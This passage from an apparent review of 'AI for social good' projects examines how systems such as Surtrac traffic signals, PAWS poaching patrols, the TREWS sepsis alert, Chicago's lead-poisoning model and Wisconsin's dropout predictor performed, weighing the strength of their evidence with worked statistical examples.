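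Giving communities that power raises the question of who speaks for them. Lin and colleagues interviewed staff at organisations, not the farmers, refugees or patients those organisations serve. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) reviewed 37 AI projects and found that researchers often did not properly document how they recruited participants, so it is hard to tell whose views they heard. Participation also takes time that small organisations may not have. One researcher told Majumdar and colleagues that a partner's staff were doing unpaid work outside their job descriptions.

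People within one organisation may also want different things. Another of Majumdar's interviewees visited a wildlife agency where a senior official was enthusiastic about using AI for conservation. The rangers were completely opposed and told the researchers they needed better shoes and guns.

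## How the systems the report praised have performed since

Hager and colleagues wanted researchers to measure what AI achieves in practice, but by 2017 several of their examples had been tested mainly on historical data. One exception was Surtrac, a traffic-light control system that Smith's group at Carnegie Mellon University had tested on Pittsburgh streets.

### Surtrac traffic signals

Surtrac plans green time around the vehicles approaching a junction, whereas most traffic lights follow a fixed timetable designed for average conditions. A computer at each junction uses camera or radar data to sort the vehicles into groups, such as a queue at the light or a line of cars moving together. It then looks for the order of groups that causes the least total delay, and it can revise this schedule every second. The junctions coordinate without a central computer. Each one sends its neighbours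 a forecast of the traffic it is about to release, so they can plan for vehicles their own sensors can't detect yet.

The forecasts help a junction decide which road should go first. In an invented example, two cars on a side street need 4 seconds to cross, ten cars on the main road need 20 seconds, and changing the lights takes 5 seconds. If all twelve cars are waiting and the side street goes first, ten cars wait 9 seconds each, or 90 car-seconds in total. If the main road goes first, two cars wait 25 seconds each, or 50 car-seconds, so the main road should go first. But if a neighbouring junction forecasts that the ten cars are still 9 seconds away, the side street can clear and the lights can change by the time they arrive, so nobody waits.

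In *SURTRAC*, Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013) describe the first pilot, at nine junctions in the East Liberty neighbourhood. They drove the 12 busiest routes through the area with a GPS app running, first under the old signals in March 2012 and then under Surtrac in June. Each set of drives consisted of 12 runs on ordinary weekdays and one in a Friday rush hour.

| Time of day | Cut in travel time | Cut in waiting time | Cut in emissions |
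|---|---|---|---|
| Morning rush | 30% | 48% | 24% |
| Midday | 33% | 50% | 29% |
| Afternoon rush | 23% | 36% | 18% |
| Evening | 18% | 28% | 14% |
| Overall | 26% | 41% | 21% |

Hager and colleagues repeated the overall results accurately. The improvements are large, and traffic was about 5 percent heavier in June, which should have made Surtrac's task harder. But three or four runs per period is a small sample, and the developers were testing their own system. They also estimated emissions from a fuel consumption model instead of measuring them. Some drivers lost out, since four of the 12 routes got worse on at least one measure in the morning, four in the afternoon and four in the evening, though not always the same four.

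Later measurements on a corridor of 23 junctions, taken with Surtrac on and with it off, showed less uniform results. Drivers stopped less often and westbound trips became faster in both rush hours, but midday speeds fell on Centre Avenue. Stan Caldwell of Carnegie Mellon told Route Fifty (*Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow*, 2022) that the signals adjusted by themselves when a nearby bridge closed for almost six months, and again on the day it reopened. Engineers would normally have had to retime the lights for such a change.

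Pedestrians complained of endless waits at lights that the system had optimised for cars, according to Mobility Lab's *In Pittsburgh, machine learning improves traffic for all road users* (2018). This follows from the original calculation, which minimised vehicle delay and did not count the time pedestrians spent waiting. The developers responded with a new version that coordinates the traffic lights with the walk signals. Using early data, Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* forecast that this would increase walking time by 20 to 70 percent, depending on the junction.

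Mobility Lab also suggested that smoother traffic might encourage more people to drive until the roads filled up again. The pilot could not test this because the "after" runs were done in the month the system began operating, long before people would have changed their habits. Karen Lightman, who directed the university's smart-cities institute, replied that the technology could favour buses, bicycles or cars, and that politicians and the public had to choose which to favour.

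### The planned expansion in Pittsburgh

By 2017 Pittsburgh had 50 Surtrac junctions, and Hager and colleagues wrote that the city had plans and funds in place for 150 more. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Surtrac for the People* (2018) said that federal and state grants would help pay for them. A month later, Bauder's *Pittsburgh expanding system of ‘smart’ traffic lights to ease congestion* (2018) reported that the city expected to install the new signals within two years.

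Pittsburgh's expansion of Surtrac was still only a plan in May 2022, according to Route Fifty. That October, Thompson-Graves (2022), in *City of Pittsburgh*, a presentation to regional transport officials, listed the adaptive signal system as something the city had yet to buy and did not name a supplier, so the new junctions might not use Surtrac. In December 2024, a state plan listed by ConstructConnect, a construction-data company, still had the first phase in "future development", with a call for bids expected in August 2025. For the second phase, ConstructConnect (2024) gave a date of July 2026. Pittsburgh's project, which won $10.9 million in 2016, is not among the nine that the Federal Highway Administration's *2025 Program Report* (2026) lists as finished by 31 March 2025.

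Surtrac did better as a product. Smith's company, Rapid Flow Technologies, sold it to other cities, and the Canadian traffic-technology firm Miovision bought the company in 2022. By then 350 junctions had the system, according to EP&T Magazine's *Miovision acquires Rapid Flow*. The article reports that Surtrac cuts travel time by 25 percent and waiting by 40 percent, but those are the results from the nine junctions in 2012. A city with different roads or better existing signals could gain much less.

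Smith and colleagues projected that the pilot area would produce 588 fewer tonnes of emissions a year, nearly all carbon dioxide. The report's national figure for congestion, 50 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year, is impossible. The most likely explanation is that someone wrote "tons" instead of "pounds". The Texas A&M researchers whose work Hager and colleagues cited on the cost of congestion had earlier estimated 56 billion pounds for 2011. Fifty billion pounds is about 23 million metric tons, a plausible amount for American traffic jams.

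### PAWS and poaching patrols

Tambe, Fang and their colleagues developed PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, to help game wardens decide where to patrol. A machine-learning model uses records of past patrols to predict where poachers will strike. A second program plans routes using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. PAWS relies on poachers' past behavior, whereas earlier security programs of this kind assumed a perfectly rational opponent who would always pick the best target. Hager and colleagues wrote that the aim was to deter as many poachers as possible at the lowest cost, but they gave no results.

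*Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) describes a one-month trial in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. Rangers searched two seldom-patrolled areas where the model predicted poaching, and found snares and an elephant with its tusks cut off. This was encouraging, but the trial could not show how much the prediction had helped, because rangers did not do similar searches in areas where the model predicted no poaching.

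Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2020) made that comparison in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*. Rangers patrolled areas of high, medium and low predicted risk in two very different parks, Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. In both, they found more signs of poaching in the high-risk areas, even allowing for how much ground they covered. The paper also estimates that better patrol plans could increase the detection of snares by 30 percent, but this figure was calculated from past data, not measured in the field tests.

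Finding more snares is useful because the ones rangers remove can no longer kill animals. But it doesn't show that there is less poaching. As with the zebra surveys, the count depends on both how many there are and what share the searchers find.

Suppose poachers set 1,000 snares and rangers find 10 percent of them, or 100. If better routes double that to 20 percent, the rangers will find 200, although poachers are setting as many as before. If poachers then set half as many snares, the rangers will find 100 again. A park manager who looked only at the number of snares found would mistake the drop in poaching for a failure.

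*Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) used patrol records from Uganda to examine whether patrols deter poaching. Where rangers increased their patrols, poaching fell in the following period, but poachers moved to neighbouring areas. A patrol plan can therefore reduce poaching in the areas it covers and still save few animals across the park. To measure the full effect, researchers would have to compare whole parks, and preferably count animals as well as snares. Tambe's group has also worked on adding PAWS to SMART, software that parks already use to record patrols, with the goal of reaching 800 parks.

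### The sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hager and colleagues wrote that 750,000 Americans a year developed its severe forms, that each hour of delayed treatment increased mortality by 7 to 8 percent, and that prompt treatment could reduce deaths by more than half. They concluded that an early warning could save many lives, and gave the example of TREWScore, which calculates a patient's risk of septic shock from measurements that hospitals already collect, such as heart rate and laboratory results. One of its developers was David N. Hager, a critical-care doctor, who is not the Gregory Hager who led the report.

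The evidence at the time was a retrospective test from 2015. At one setting, TREWScore flagged 85 percent of the patients who later developed septic shock, typically more than a day in advance, but also a third of the patients who did not develop it. Doctors who receive that many false alarms may start to ignore them, so the score's benefit depends on how staff respond.

A later version, TREWS, went into use at five hospitals. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *Nature Medicine*. The system monitored 590,736 patients, but the main analysis covered only 6,877 patients with sepsis who had set off an alert before receiving antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a staff member confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

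This would be a large benefit if quick confirmation caused it. But nobody assigned patients to the two groups at random. Staff may have been quicker to confirm sepsis in patients with typical symptoms than in those with several other illnesses, who were more likely to die anyway. An invented example with 200 patients shows how much this could matter.

| | Death rate | Confirmed quickly | Confirmed late or never |
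|---|---|---|---|
| Typical symptoms | 10% | 70 patients, 7 deaths | 30 patients, 3 deaths |
| Complicated illness | 20% | 40 patients, 8 deaths | 60 patients, 12 deaths |
| All patients | 15% | 110 patients, 15 deaths (13.6%) | 90 patients, 15 deaths (16.7%) |

Here the death rate is 3 percentage points lower after a quick confirmation, even though speed made no difference to anyone. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were and for other recorded differences, which would remove much of this problem. They could not adjust for what the records lacked, such as a doctor's impression of a patient or how busy the ward was. The comparison also leaves out hospitals without TREWS, since it includes only patients who had an alert. A stronger test would introduce the system in randomly chosen hospitals or wards first and compare all their sepsis patients with those elsewhere.

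Several of the researchers, including Saria, had a financial interest in Bayesian Health, the company Saria founded to sell the system. This is another reason to want an independent trial, though it doesn't make the result wrong. The system received US clearance on 30 April 2026. Clearance lets a company market a medical device for a stated purpose, and regulators do not generally require a randomised trial showing that the device reduces deaths.

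### Lead poisoning in Chicago

Cities often learn that a home contains dangerous lead only when a blood test finds a high lead level in a child who lives there. Ghani's group and Chicago's health department built a model to find such homes earlier, using past blood tests, inspection results, building age and condition, and information about the families. Hager and colleagues wrote that the city was running a trial of the model and connecting it to hospital records, so that inspectors could deal with the lead before a child was born.

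In *Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict Childhood Lead Poisoning*, Potash, Ghani and colleagues (2020) tested the model's predictions. They developed the model with data on children born between 2007 and 2012, then applied it to 6,812 children born in 2013 whose families used a public nutrition programme. If the city had resources to help 5 percent of these children, it could choose the 341 with the highest scores. About 53 of those 341 later had high levels of lead in their blood, a positive predictive value of 15.5 percent.

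The 53 children made up only 16.2 percent of all the cases, a share known as the model's sensitivity. There must therefore have been about

53 / 0.162 ≈ 327 cases,

and the model missed around 274 of them, or 84 percent. A perfect model would have found them all, because the list had room for 341 names.

The model was still much better than the alternatives. A random list of 341 children would have included about 16 cases, and a simpler statistical model the researchers tested found about 27. For a city with few inspectors, finding twice as many cases with the same number of visits is a real improvement. But a health department that assumed children with low scores were safe would miss most of those who needed help, so the model cannot replace routine blood tests.

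The validation was also retrospective. Even a correct prediction protects a child only if the family lets an inspector in, the inspector finds the lead, and the landlord removes it in time. To measure whether the predictions protect children, the city would have to offer early inspections to randomly chosen high-risk families and compare their children's blood tests with those of similar families who weren't offered them.

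### Police officers and school students

Ghani's group also built a model that scores police officers' risk of "adverse incidents" such as misconduct, so that supervisors can offer training or other support. Hager and colleagues wrote that, compared with the existing warning system, it identified 10 to 20 percent more of the officers who later had such an incident and raised 50 to 60 percent fewer false alarms. These figures measure the model's predictions and don't show that the support prevented any incidents. A department can also only train a model on misconduct that somebody recorded.

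In *Predicting Police Misconduct*, Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024) used data from Chicago and found that misconduct is partly predictable, and that the predictions do not simply pick out the most active officers. Machine learning predicted misconduct better than a count of past complaints, but the count was cheaper to use and still accurate enough to make prevention worthwhile, provided that the training or other help for officers works.

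Hager and colleagues made a more modest claim about schools, that several districts were working with universities to identify students unlikely to graduate on time. The best evidence on whether this helps comes from a separate system in Wisconsin, which has scored students across the state for about a decade. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared students just above the system's cut-off for a high-risk label with students just below it. The two groups were almost identical except for the label, so any difference in graduation should be due to what schools did with the warning.

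The system was good at ranking students by their risk of dropping out. The warnings may have raised graduation by a few percent, but the researchers could not rule out zero effect. *False Alarm* (Feathers, 2023), an investigation for The Markup, reported that when the system predicted a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. These false alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic students than for white students. The system could rank students well and still be wrong this often because most students graduate, so even a group with several times the usual risk may consist mainly of students who will.

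Perdomo and colleagues also questioned the need for individual scores. In Wisconsin, a student's chance of graduating depended so heavily on the school and district that officials could target help just as efficiently by choosing schools as by scoring students. They could spend the money on teachers or tutoring without labelling any student as a likely dropout.
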